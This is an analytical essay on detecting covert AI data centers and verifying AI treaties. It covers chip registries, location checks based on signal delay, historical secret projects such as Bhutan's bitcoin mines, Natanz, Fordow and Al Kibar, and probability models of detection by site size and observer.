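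The chips in a remainder like this could be in ordinary commercial data centers that nobody has researched, in universities, or in warehouses, so the remainder is not evidence of a secret site. The calculation also cannot rule out a secret site, because even the narrowest range in the table, for legal imports, is 175,000 H100e wide, more than twice Horinger's capacity. Chip accounting would be a much stronger test in a country that makes no chips and imports few, where a single unexplained shipment would stand out.

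### Registries and location checks

A chip registry would replace much of this estimation with a list of each chip's serial number, owner and location. Owners would have to report every sale or move. If some chips could not be located, the registry would show which ones they were and who had to account for them.

Inspectors wouldn't have to check every entry. If a share f of the registered chips were missing and inspectors checked n at random, then

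chance of finding at least one missing = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 2% were missing, checking 150 would reveal the problem 95% of the time. But the inspectors would have to switch the servers on, because counting alone did not expose the replicas in the Super Micro case.

A chip could also help to prove its own location. In one design, a trusted computer at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the computer measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so

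maximum distance in kilometres = 100 × round-trip delay in milliseconds

A reply that reaches Singapore after 5 milliseconds must come from a chip within 500 kilometres. Guangzhou, in southern China, is about 2,600 kilometres away, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. A slow network can make a chip look farther away than it is, but nothing can make its signal travel faster than light. The check depends on the key staying inside the chip, and it gives only a region, not an address. A chip that is offline can't reply, though a missing reply would still be a useful cue if the owner had to explain it.

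*Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes location verification as a key proposal for enforcing export controls. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) lists facility inspections, company attestations and location signals as the permitted methods. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that congressional leaders agreed in early December 2026 to attach three chip-export bills to the annual defence bill.

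The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposes the act and has called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could track the chips, but never put that in writing. Nvidia has announced a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centers and might show which country the chips are in. The tool makes the claim of infeasibility less plausible, at least when the chips' owners cooperate. Locating chips whose owners don't cooperate is harder, and it is fair to call that untested.

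Other critics think the act is too weak. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) examines the version that a House committee passed in March, which allows "periodic" audits as one of several alternatives. Rehman, who has no legal training, argues that inspections must be random or at very short notice, because otherwise the owner can prepare for them. The Super Micro case supports this objection, since the conspirators allegedly had time to set up thousands of replicas. Rehman also considers the deadlines too long, including up to a year before exported chips need any security mechanism.

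Some new records will exist whatever happens to the act. In November 2026, the Commerce Department announced that exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would need licences unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States. Licence applications give the government a partial list of buyers and destinations in countries for which few such records existed before. The public will probably not see most of this information, so open-source analysts may benefit only through leaks, court cases and official statements.

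Location checks would have exposed the Super Micro replicas, which couldn't have answered a signal. The checks would have been much less useful against Moonshot's alleged use of chips in Thailand. If the seller had declared Thailand as the destination, the chips would have passed, and only information about the customer could have revealed who was using them. American rules also can't add a security mechanism to Huawei's chips, and Chinese-made chips already provide about half of the computing that ChinaTalk counts inside China.

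## How long earlier secret projects stayed hidden

No government is publicly known to have hidden a large AI data center, so any estimate of how long one would likely go unnoticed has to come from other secret projects. The closest precedent is a group of bitcoin mines that the government of Bhutan began building in the Himalayas in 2020. Three secret nuclear sites, two in Iran and one in Syria, have less in common with a data center, but they are still useful because foreign intelligence services were looking for sites like them and the main dates are fairly well documented.

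### Bhutan's bitcoin mines

A bitcoin mine looks like an AI data center from the outside, and both need imported chips and a large, steady power supply. Bhutan has cheap hydropower and sells most of its summer surplus to India. Its state investment company, Druk Holding and Investments (DHI), decided to use some of that power for mining.

Accounts differ on when Bhutan started mining Bitcoin. The head of DHI dated the first mining to 2018, according to The World's *A tiny Himalayan nation's big crypto gamble* (2025). The International Monetary Fund's *Bhutan 2024 Article IV Consultation* (2024) gives 2022. Li and Hassan's *A Remote Himalayan Kingdom Bet Big on Bitcoin Mining* (2025) has the most detailed history. It describes a 2019 research project in which two computers overheated the office, a first mine that broke ground near the Dochula Pass in late 2020, and four mines built or under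 construction by 2022. The 2018 date may refer to early trials, and the 2022 date to mining at full scale.

Bitcoin's public ledger supports the later start. Blockworks traced DHI's first identified bitcoin to February 2021 and found that it came from AntPool, a service that lets miners combine their computing power and share the proceeds. Late 2020 is therefore a reasonable date for when construction began.

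The mines were fairly large. The IMF puts DHI's capacity at 420 MW, and The Bhutanese's *DHI Clarifies That It Retains More Than 10,000 Bitcoins* gives under 500 MW for 2026. By comparison, Colossus 1 in Memphis has 340 MW of IT power. If the 420 MW were spread evenly over four sites, each would have about 105 MW. Clymer's classifier found every data center above 10 MW in its sample.

Outsiders learned of the mines in April 2023, largely by accident. Two cryptocurrency lenders, BlockFi and Celsius, had gone bankrupt, and the proceedings made their transaction records public. *Forbes* found DHI in those records and reported that it had borrowed millions of dollars' worth of digital assets. DHI then confirmed that it was also mining, according to The Bhutanese's *DHI confirms that it is mining Digital Assets*. This was about two and a half years after the first ground-breaking and 26 months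 after DHI began receiving bitcoin.

Finding the buildings took longer. *Forbes* looked for the four mines by studying satellite images and talking to people familiar with the project, and published its findings in November 2023. *Gambling to develop* (Yusuf, 2026) places them on the site of an abandoned "education city", near the Dochula Pass, and near the towns of Trongsa and Dagana. The government still wouldn't disclose most of the locations in June 2025. Li and Hassan used officials' statements and images from Planet to count at least six working mines. That count would fit DHI's four mines plus two that the Singaporean company Bitdeer had financed.

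Someone could probably have found the mines in the images earlier, but only with a reason to examine Bhutan's mountainsides. A reporter from The World who visited one mine could barely see its teal roof through the pines. But the machines drowned out the sounds of the forest, so people living nearby may have noticed the mine long before any analyst did.

### Clues with other explanations

The strongest early clue was in Bhutan's import statistics. In late 2022, Business Bhutan's *Import surge drives up nine-month trade deficit to Nu 13.7bn* listed "processing units" among the country's ten largest imports. The economists it consulted blamed the growing deficit on commodity and fuel prices. Business Bhutan's *Nu 34bn generated from export of top 10 commodities in 2022* reported that Bhutan imported 11.9 billion ngultrum (about $150 million) of these units in all of 2022. The units had overtaken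 diesel as the largest import, but the article didn't explain why.

That is nearly $200 of processors per person in a country of 780,000. Asia News Network's *Bhutan invests USD 539 million on cryptocurrency* later reported that DHI had borrowed money to import IT equipment for mining, which probably explains most of these imports. An analyst who routinely checked small countries for unusual computer imports would probably have noticed Bhutan. Reporters used the import figures, but mainly to support a story they already had.

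Electricity figures were more ambiguous. In February 2023, two months before the disclosure, *Bhutan imports nearly Nu 800 M worth of electricity in 2022* (2023), by the national broadcaster BBS, reported record winter imports from India and a peak demand of 670 MW. Bhutan's hydropower plants can generate only about 415 MW in winter, when the rivers are low. BBS attributed the demand to heating, construction and new industry, all plausible causes.

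Mines running at their full 420 MW would have accounted for 63% of that peak. They probably weren't running at full power, because DHI says it either shuts machines down in winter or imports power for them when the price is low enough. The effect was easier to see in annual exports. The World Bank's *Bhutan Development Update* (2024) reports that hydropower exports to India fell by 13.2% in the fiscal year to June 2023, and links the decline to the mines' consumption. But that explanation came a year after DHI confirmed the mining.

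The original statistics on Bhutan's foreign reserves were misleading because they did not show that the central bank had lent DHI $539 million from the reserves between August 2020 and April 2022. In May 2022, the IMF's *Bhutan 2022 Article IV Consultation* (2022) projected reserves of $1.84 billion for the fiscal year ending that June. The World Bank now gives $833 million for the end of that fiscal year. It also reports that the December 2021 figure was retroactively cut from $1.437 billion to $970 million to account for the loan.

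Several groups outside the government knew something about the project, and a journalist or intelligence officer could have learned of the mines from any of them. The equipment maker Bitmain had sold DHI hardware, advisers in Singapore and Malaysia had helped by telephone, and DHI was a customer of the two lenders, whose records became public only when they went bankrupt.

Relying on a single source can also make an active operation look as if it has stopped. In 2026, cryptocurrency news sites reported that Bhutan had stopped mining because new coins no longer appeared in the wallets monitored by the tracking company Arkham. According to The Bhutanese, DHI had moved to professional custodians and was mining at full capacity. The newspaper checked domestic electricity data and found that much of the power was still going to the mines.

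### Natanz

The Natanz plant in central Iran enriches uranium in fast-spinning machines called centrifuges. Construction began in 2000 or 2001. The builders dug a pit for two very large halls, which they later covered with concrete and earth.

On 14 August 2002, an Iranian opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, described the Natanz site at a press conference in Washington. It gave the location and the names of companies involved, but said the plant was for producing nuclear fuel and did not identify it as an enrichment plant. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, then obtained commercial satellite images of the site. It published them in December and concluded that the plant was probably for enrichment. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visited in February 2003 and saw centrifuges.

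American intelligence had apparently been watching Natanz before the press conference, though when it first noticed the site isn't public. Some later accounts suggest that a government gave the opposition group its information. If so, the public learned of Natanz when somebody chose to reveal it, and the site went undetected for less than the one to two and a half years between ground-breaking and disclosure.

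### Fordow

Fordow is a smaller enrichment plant, designed for about 3,000 centrifuges, inside a mountain near the Iranian city of Qom. Iran told the IAEA that construction began in the second half of 2007, but the agency replied that commercial satellite images showed construction between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006. The earlier work may have been for an ordinary military tunnel, so 2006 is probably a better start date for the nuclear project.

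American officials later said that Western intelligence services had noticed digging there in 2006. A tunnel can serve many purposes, and the officials said they were not confident that the site was for enrichment until early 2009. By then they had other intelligence and construction was further along. Iran told the IAEA about the plant on 21 September 2009, apparently after learning that foreign governments knew. Four days later, the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced its existence.

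Independent analysts located the tunnel entrances in commercial images within days of the announcement, although they could have bought images of the same mountain for years beforehand.

### Al Kibar

According to the CIA, Syria began building a nuclear reactor near Al Kibar, in its eastern desert, in 2001. American analysts had suspected for some time that Syria and North Korea were cooperating on nuclear work, and in 2005 they received indications of a joint project in the region. They searched satellite images and by 2006 had found a large building near the Euphrates, but they couldn't tell what it was for. From above it was a plain square about 47 metres wide.

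In spring 2007, photographs from inside the building confirmed that it held a nuclear reactor closely resembling the one at Yongbyon in North Korea. Israeli agents had reportedly copied the photographs from the computer of a Syrian nuclear official visiting Vienna. Israel bombed the building on 6 September 2007, before the reactor had started.

The Institute for Science and International Security identified the building in commercial images that October, after press reports of the strike narrowed the search to a stretch of the Euphrates. The U.S. government confirmed the finding and released the interior photographs in April 2008. The IAEA, which had to rely on the cleared site and other evidence, concluded in 2011 that the building was very likely a reactor.

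### The delays compared

| Site | Construction began | First known detection by an intelligence service | Public disclosure | Years to first detection | Years to disclosure | Deciding evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhutan's mines | Late 2020 | None known | April 2023 | Unknown | About 2.5 | Bankruptcy records, then DHI's confirmation |
| Natanz | 2000 or 2001 | By mid-2002 | August 2002 | At most 2.5 | 1 to 2.5 | An opposition group's sources, then images and inspections |
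| Fordow | 2006, or 2002 if the early tunnelling counts | 2006 | September 2009 | Less than 1, or about 4 | About 3, or 7 | Secret intelligence, including images |
| Al Kibar | 2001 | 2005 or 2006 | October 2007 | 4 to 5 | 6 to 7 | Photographs from inside |

Three of the four projects became public roughly one to three years after construction began, assuming work on Fordow started in 2006. Al Kibar took at least twice as long. Four cases are far too few for a reliable average, and Fordow's start date is uncertain enough that its delay could be seven years instead of three.

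Intelligence services found out earlier than the public. They knew about the work at Fordow three years before the announcement. The first-detection column is therefore more relevant to a government judging whether it would notice a secret project, and the disclosure column is more relevant to a journalist or research group. The first-detection figures are only upper limits, because agencies have good reasons not to reveal how early they noticed something.

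No one outside government found any of the four sites by searching satellite images without a lead. The leads came from people, documents or a bombing. Images were then very useful for finding the exact location and checking the leads.

### Images that nobody had examined or understood

After the strike on Al Kibar, the satellite company GeoEye found a September 2003 picture of the building in its archive. Anyone could have bought it four years before the public heard of the reactor. But a customer would have needed a reason to ask for that area of desert, and the picture alone would have shown only a large square building under construction.

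More images would have solved only the first of these problems. Even with spies and the best satellites in the world, American analysts who examined the building in 2006 needed about a year, and photographs from inside, to learn that it was a reactor. They also watched the digging at Fordow for more than two years before they were confident about its purpose.

Knowing what to look for can make hidden sites much faster to find. *Eyes in the Sky* (Korda, 2026) describes how Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists used a short Chinese state television clip of a military exercise to find a 1,000-square-kilometre missile training area, where inflatable domes covered new silos under construction. In 2021, other researchers who knew about the domes found three more fields, with room for 320 silos, within a month.

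China seems to have started the first of those silo fields about 15 months before researchers reported it, and the other two only a few months before. The domes were meant partly to hide the silos from satellites, but researchers identified the silos by them. This is the most encouraging precedent for an analyst, though many researchers were already watching China, and it built hundreds of silos to the same pattern.

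A large AI data center should be easier to recognise than a tunnel or a plain square building, because its cooling equipment and generators usually stand outdoors. But it can still go unnoticed if nobody examines the images. Bhutan's mines were also large industrial sites with heavy power equipment, and the public learned of them only when a lender's records became public.

### Projects missing from the sample

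The table includes only projects that somebody found. If another country built a similar site and nobody has noticed it, its delay is already longer than some of those in the table, but it can't appear there.

A historian who studies only the known cases can greatly underestimate how long secret sites stay hidden. Suppose many secret sites were started ten years ago and each has had a 10% chance of discovery every year. On average, a site will be found in its tenth year. But only 65% of the sites would have been found by today, on average between their fourth and fifth years, which is less than half the true average.

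The same problem affects claims about inspections. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds that the strongest widely used systems for verifying nuclear treaties have had no known major failures. That is good evidence, but a violation that was never discovered would not appear in the record. An older system, designed mainly to check facilities that countries had declared, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Baker notes that the weapons programmes behind those sites were all discovered or abandoned before they produced a weapon.

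Undiscovered nuclear programmes are probably rare. A country that built weapons in secret would eventually have a motive to test them or let its enemies know about them, and decades have passed since most of the suspected programmes began. It is less certain that undiscovered data centers are rare, because a government could use one for years without ever wanting to announce it, and until recently hardly anyone was looking for them.

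Selection can also bias the table in the other direction, toward secrets that lasted for years. People write books about those, while a site that an intelligence service noticed in its first month may never become public or may attract little attention. The four cases are included partly because they are famous and have usable dates. The table can't show which bias is larger.

### How an AI data center would differ

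Iran and Syria were among the most closely watched countries in the world, and several well-funded intelligence services were searching specifically for nuclear work. Nobody is known to have been searching for computers in Bhutan. Bhutan's bitcoin mines stayed hidden at least as much because of this lack of interest as because of secrecy, and a similar project in a country already under suspicion would probably have been discovered sooner. AI data centers now attract far more attention than bitcoin mines did in 2021, but still much less than nuclear sites, especially outside the United States and China.

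Satellite imagery has improved much since these projects began. Korda recalls that in 2010 the best affordable commercial images had a resolution of close to one metre, whereas several companies now offer 25 centimetres or better. That gives 16 times as many pixels for the same area. In 2001, Landsat images with 30-metre pixels would have shown the Al Kibar building as two or three pixels. Sentinel-2, which images a site every few days, would show it as about 22.

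Radar has become more useful too. Korda describes coherent change detection, in which software compares radar images of the same place from different dates. It can reveal that heavy vehicles have been using an unpaved road even when the road looks unchanged in an ordinary picture. This could help detect a remote building site, although an analyst would still have to choose which roads to check.

An AI data center also needs far more electricity than the nuclear sites did. Fordow's 3,000 centrifuges probably needed no more than a few megawatts, which a small substation could supply. The high-voltage line or power plant supplying a 100 MW data center may be easier to notice than the building.

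The difference in cost between Bhutan's mines and AI data centers is just as important. If the central bank's $539 million paid for all 420 MW, the mines cost about $1.3 million per megawatt. At Epoch AI's rate of $38 million per megawatt, AI data centers with the same capacity would cost about $16 billion, or 30 times as much. That is roughly five times Bhutan's annual economic output, so Bhutan could not have paid for them out of its reserves, though a much richer country could.

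These differences suggest that someone would notice a large AI site sooner than the table implies, particularly if governments were looking, but they aren't enough to estimate precisely how much sooner. Most of them help only an observer who checks the relevant images or records. In Bhutan, a newspaper published the import figures, but no one publicly drew the right conclusion from them.

The same delay in detection is more serious for a data center than for a nuclear plant because a data center is built faster. All three nuclear sites took years to build, so they became known before they were working. Bhutan's first mine was producing bitcoin within months of the start of construction. If a covert AI data center started running within eight months, as Colossus 2 did, and stayed hidden for two and a half years, as Bhutan's mines did, its owner could use it for almost two years before the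 public knew it existed.

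## How likely a secret buildout in a remote country is to be noticed

Somebody would very probably notice a covert 1 GW data center before it opened, even in a remote country. A 10 MW site could run for years without anyone abroad knowing. At around 100 MW, detection depends mostly on whether anybody is looking. These are judgments, because the nearest precedents are bitcoin mines and nuclear plants.

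A discovery also has to come early enough to matter. Parshall aims for discovery within two years, a target based on the longest training run worth starting:

longest run in years = 1 ÷ (growth of computing per dollar + growth of algorithmic efficiency + growth of spending)

The growth rates are yearly and continuously compounded. If a run takes longer than the formula's result, a developer who starts later with better chips and methods will overtake it. Under a strict treaty, Parshall assumes growth of 6%, 50% and 3% a year, which gives about 740 days. At today's pace, computing per dollar grows 1.37-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, so the formula gives less than nine months even if spending stays flat. An observer who needed two years to find a site would then miss its first training run.

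### Combining weak signals

Suppose three kinds of evidence could reveal a site: satellite images, trade records and human sources. If they are independent, the chance that all three fail is the product of their separate chances of failing:

chance of missing the site = (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × (1 − p₃)

For illustration, suppose the yearly chance of detecting the site is 30% from images, 30% from trade records and 40% from human sources. The chance of missing it for a year is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.294, so the chance of detecting it is 71%. Over two years, the chance of missing it is 0.294², or 0.086, and the chance of detecting it rises to 91%.

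That is a high figure for three weak signals, and it depends heavily on their independence. Now suppose there is a 20% chance that nobody is watching the country at all. In that case all three signals fail together, however good each might have been:

chance of detection = (1 − chance that nobody is watching) × (1 − 0.294ⁿ)

where n is the number of years.

| Years | Somebody is certainly watching | 20% chance that nobody is watching |
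|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 56% |
| 2 | 91% | 73% |
| 3 | 97% | 78% |
| 5 | Over 99% | 80% |

The last column can never exceed 80%, no matter how long the site runs. Better instruments would help only a little. Doubling the yearly chance of noticing the site in images to 60% would raise the two-year figure from 73% to 78%, while halving the chance that nobody is watching would raise it to 82%.

The shared failure also makes a lack of discoveries weaker evidence that no site exists. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that a country has a covert site, and two years pass without a discovery. The analyst should lower that estimate to about 1% if somebody was certain to be watching, but only to about 3% if there was a 20% chance that nobody was watching. If a site does exist, two years without a discovery raise the chance that nobody is watching it from 20% to 74%, so the chance of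 a discovery in the third year is only 18%.

The three signals are not fully independent. Open-source analysts seldom find a secret site in satellite images without a lead from another source. If images only confirm what analysts have learned from other evidence, the calculation should leave them out, which lowers the two-year figure from 73% to 66%.

### Why signals fail together in remote places

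The utility, an environmental law group, reporters and satellite analysts each followed Colossus 1 in Memphis for their own reasons and with their own sources, so if any one of them had lost interest, the others would have continued.

In a remote country, a single cause can block several kinds of evidence at once. The same government may control the electricity company, the customs agency and the newspapers. Satellite operators take their sharpest pictures where customers request them, and few customers request pictures of remote, uninhabited areas. An intelligence agency may assign one analyst to several countries, to follow armed groups or elections. Public evidence can then go unexplained, as Bhutan's import figures did.

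Remoteness helps an observer in some ways. There are fewer factories and warehouses to confuse with a data center, and a large load stands out more in a small country's electricity statistics. A steady 200 MW load would more than double Rwanda's electricity use. These advantages make the individual signals clearer, but they help only if somebody checks those signals.

The 20% in the example is a guess, and the right figure varies a lot between countries. For a country that several intelligence services already suspect of secret weapons work, 5% might be reasonable, which would give an 87% chance of detection within two years. For Bhutan in 2020, 50% would not have been too high, which would give a 46% chance of detection over the same period.

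### Estimates by size, phase and observer

The next table gives rough chances that an observer would detect a single covert site in a remote country. The figures for operation cover the first two years at a site the observer missed during construction. The intelligence service in the table is actively looking for data centers in the region. Nobody has tested such estimates, and another analyst could reasonably differ on many of them by 20 percentage points.

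| IT power | Open-source analysts, construction | Open-source analysts, operation | Intelligence service, construction | Intelligence service, operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | Under 10% | Under 10% | 10–30% | 10–30% |
| 100 MW | 25–50% | 20–40% | 60–85% | 40–65% |
| 1 GW | 80–95% | 50–80% | Over 95% | Over 80% |

At the midpoints, open-source analysts would find a 100 MW site by the end of its second year of operation about 56% of the time, and the intelligence service about 87%. A service that was not looking in the region might do little better than the open-source analysts.

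A 10 MW site is hard to find mainly because it is small. It holds about 12,000 H100e, costs around $400 million and fits into a modest building. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that its cooling should still stand out to anyone who examines the site. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do, so a row of towers beside a 2,000-square-metre building is unusual. That helps an analyst who already has an image of the building, but a site this small may not produce a news report, power line or large shipment that would lead anyone to look there.

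Data centers below 10 MW lack even this unusual feature. At 1 MW, a data center can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and at 100 kilowatts it can fit into a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that the world has 10,000 to 30,000 data centers above 100 kilowatts, so even with a complete list, inspectors would still have to rule out thousands of ordinary ones.

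A 100 MW site leaves much more evidence, including large transformers, a high-voltage line or a power station, and about $4 billion of spending. Open-source analysts could confirm it quickly from images once they had a lead, but their figures in the table are low because they may never get one. Bhutan's mines were about this size, and the public learned of them only through the bankruptcy of two lenders. An intelligence service can also get leads from informants, intercepted messages and bank transfers, which is the main reason its figures are higher.

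A 1 GW site would need more power than the entire grid of many small countries can supply. Building it would take thousands of workers and cost about $38 billion. Open-source analysts might still miss it for a while if the country kept foreigners out, but they would have many separate chances to find it.

As with announced sites, construction is usually the better time to look. The figures for operation are lower partly for this reason and partly because a site that nobody noticed during construction is more likely to be in a place where nobody is watching. Operation creates some new evidence, including heat, electricity use, network traffic and staff who know what the computers are for, but an intelligence service can use most of it better than the public can. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that an underwater site would be much harder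 to detect after construction than during it, but that underground sites and sites that resemble ordinary industrial buildings may be easier to detect at that stage than underwater ones.

### From a building to an owner

The estimates above cover detection alone. Identification and attribution each add a step that can fail, so the chances multiply:

chance of attribution = chance of detection × chance of identification after detection × chance of attribution after identification

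The earlier example gave a 73% chance of detection. If an observer who notices the site has an 80% chance of recognising it as an AI data center, and then a 60% chance of establishing who uses it, the chance of identification is 58% and the chance of attribution is 35%. These inputs are also invented, but they show how an observer could be likely to notice a site and still unlikely to name its user within two years.

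Larger sites are easier to identify because few other projects need a gigawatt of power and a matching amount of outdoor cooling. A 100 MW site might be a bitcoin mine. At 10 MW, an observer would probably need a document or an informant to be sure what the site is.

Size helps less with attribution than with detection, although a very expensive site shortens the list of possible owners. Hundreds of governments and companies could spend $400 million on one project, but very few could spend $38 billion. A remote country may also only host the site, while a foreign company or government uses the chips through a private contract. An analyst could then identify the building, its location and its legal owner without knowing who was training a model there.

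### Thousands of workers and giant chillers

Epoch AI argues that a very large data center is hard to keep secret. Building a gigawatt site takes thousands of people from several organisations, and vetting all of them is difficult. The cooling equipment has to be outdoors and is large enough for satellites to see. Epoch AI therefore thinks the common comparison between AI development and the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is misleading, because a data center this large is much harder to hide.

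The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people at its peak, but most of the public learned of it only when the first bomb fell on Japan. Soviet intelligence had known about it for years through spies. A large workforce may therefore be more likely to expose a project to an intelligence service than to the public, at least where the government can punish people for talking.

The effect of workforce size also depends on how likely each worker is to reveal something. Suppose 3,000 workers each have a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of giving useful information to an outside observer. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one will do so in a year is 95%. If each worker's chance is only 1 in 10,000, that falls to 26%. At an American site, where workers can post photographs online and reporters can wait at the gate, 1 in 1,000 may be too low. In a closed country with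 guarded housing for workers, even 1 in 10,000 could be too high.

Cooling equipment is strong evidence that a site is a data center, but it is less useful for finding the site, because somebody has to look in the right place first. Epoch AI's examples come mainly from companies that weren't trying to hide their buildings, and Epoch usually started from a news report or a permit.

Epoch AI also notes that few countries can supply enough power for many gigawatt-scale sites. It calculates that a 3.3 GW data center would need about 9% of the United Kingdom's electricity, 5% of France's and 0.25% of China's. This is further reason to expect that a secret buildout would be noticed in a small or medium-sized country, where such a load would be hard to explain. The same load would barely show in China's electricity totals.

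Epoch AI's conclusion is convincing for a 1 GW data center, where several of these reasons apply at once, but it shouldn't be extended to a 10 MW one, which needs far fewer workers and much less equipment.

### The chips that Plan A could not trace

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, considered a covert project in detail for *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040. The two countries would first locate their existing chips, then move them to data centers that both can inspect.

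Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports an estimate, from the plan's supplement on covert projects, that governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips. Most of these chips are in huge data centers that are difficult to hide, and the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC would lead to most of the others.

In one branch of the scenario, a covert project has about 500,000 H100e when the world has about 200 million, or 0.25% of the total. This is consistent with the 1.5% figure if that figure refers to China's chips and China has about a sixth of the world's computing. Alexander does describe the guarantee as covering at least 98.5% of China's chips.

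The project's forecasters consider it very likely that somebody would detect a covert project of this size. They are more confident that by 2040 new technology, such as reliable lie detectors, could show that no such project exists. Their forecast about detection is plausible if the chips are all at one site. Computing capacity of 500,000 H100e would need about 420 MW of IT power with Nvidia B200s, or more than 1 GW with Huawei 910Cs at the rate Epoch AI estimates for Horinger.

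The same chips could also be split among about 40 sites of 10 MW each. Each site would be hard to find, but investigators would have 40 chances to find one. If each site had a 5% chance of being found in a given year, and the sites were independent, the chance of finding at least one that year would be 87%. At 1% per site, it would be 33%. Finding one could lead investigators to the others through a shared supplier or bank account. But if all the sites were in a region that nobody watched, their number would make little difference.

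Plan A does not rely on quick detection. According to Alexander, the forecasters calculate that a project with so little computing would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves. If that is right, inspectors would have many years to find the project. A much more efficient training method would leave them far less time and could make a smaller hidden cluster dangerous. The plan tries to slow such discoveries, but some readers doubt it would slow them enough.

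### Several layers of verification

Researchers who study AI treaty verification are generally less willing than Epoch AI to rely on spotting the buildings. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart expect distributed training to let many small data centers act as one. A group of 5,000 H100s draws only about 6 MW, and they think a national government could probably hide each such group if it already had the chips. They would therefore track advanced chips starting at the fewer than 20 plants that make them, and search for data centers as a second check.

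Scher and Thiergart rate satellite images, thermal images, human sources and financial intelligence as highly feasible within a year, meaning that no major technical obstacle prevents governments from using them. The ratings don't measure how often these methods would find a covert site. Scher and Thiergart also report low confidence in most of their ratings.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, proposes six largely independent layers:

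- security features built into the chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure quantities such as power use
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- intelligence gathering by governments

Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and open-source information as supplements because they consider them less robust than the six layers. This seems right for checking what a known data center is doing, but inspectors can't attach a sensor to a building they don't know about. Finding a hidden site would depend more on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence, and satellite images would then be valuable for checking what people had said.

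If those three layers each had a 50% chance of exposing a hidden site and were independent, together they would expose it 87.5% of the time. But they aren't fully independent, because they all depend partly on people who know about the project. Baker and colleagues say that the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes "depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices". If the staff were all loyal, or all equally afraid, the three layers together might be only slightly more likely to expose the site than one alone.

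Koopmanschap and Barten use chip records to estimate an upper limit on the size of a hidden site. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the other 4.5 million, leaving about a million untraced. A million H100s would need about 1.3 GW, so this limit rules out very little. Their more useful conclusion is that concealing 100,000 H100e would be difficult, though nobody could rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e with full confidence. They also expect the problem to shrink if governments track all new chips, because inspectors would then need to find only hidden chips that predate the treaty.

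AI research would also be hard to detect however much satellites improved. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that chips and data centers are the only inputs to AI research with a notable physical footprint, and that research needs relatively few chips. It therefore predicts that covert AI research will be harder to detect than past weapons programmes. An observer who found every large data center in the world might still miss research that allowed a small one to do the same work.

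### Foreign suppliers and contractors

A weak state could not build a large AI data center alone. It would have to buy chips, transformers and cooling equipment abroad, would probably hire foreign engineers to install them, and might need a foreign lender. The suppliers, engineers and lender would each know something about the project, and many of them would be in countries that intelligence services understand better than the remote one.

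The historical cases partly support this idea. American suspicions about Syria's work with North Korea led to the search that found the Al Kibar reactor, so Syria's dependence on a foreign partner helped expose it. But Bhutan's suppliers and lenders apparently kept quiet about its Bitcoin mines.

The number of separate foreign suppliers matters more than whether the project depends on foreign suppliers at all. If ten foreign companies each had an independent 5% chance per year of revealing the project, the chance that at least one would reveal it in a given year would be about 40%. If all ten came from one allied country whose government wanted the project kept quiet, they might behave almost like a single supplier, and the chance could be close to 5%.

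A secret buildout at a remote site is harder to notice when it has a powerful sponsor. The sponsor could provide the chips, engineers and money while the host provided land and electricity, so an intelligence service that watched only the host country could miss most of the evidence. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement expected the American and Chinese governments to be able to run covert projects with more computing power and knowledge than private groups could.

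If a poor country acts alone, its dependence on imports probably makes detection much more likely. It also lets other governments respond without reaching the site, by stopping a delivery, withdrawing engineers or refusing to supply replacement parts.

### What happens after somebody notices

After an observer notices a building, analysts still have to order sharper images, look for other explanations and find out who uses the site. Officials then have to decide whether they believe the findings, whether they can reveal how they got them, and what to do. Koopmanschap and Barten cover detection and leave the response to other research.

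Identifying a site and responding to it can use up much of the available time. After American analysts found the building at Al Kibar, they took about a year, and needed photographs from inside, to establish that it was a reactor. If identification and response together took a year, only a discovery in the first year would meet Parshall's two-year target. In the worked example, the chance of a useful discovery would fall from 73% to 56%.

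The public may be unable to tell what happened even at a known site. The United States has alleged that China carried out a secret nuclear test at Lop Nur, its established test site, on 22 June 2020. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found no sign of a test in the images, and the international monitoring network detected no matching explosion. CSIS considers the public evidence inconclusive because American agencies have other sources and China could have carefully hidden a test. Governments also disagree about what counts as a nuclear test. A dispute over a data center could also remain unresolved if the accuser kept its best evidence secret and the relevant treaty didn't clearly define a violation.

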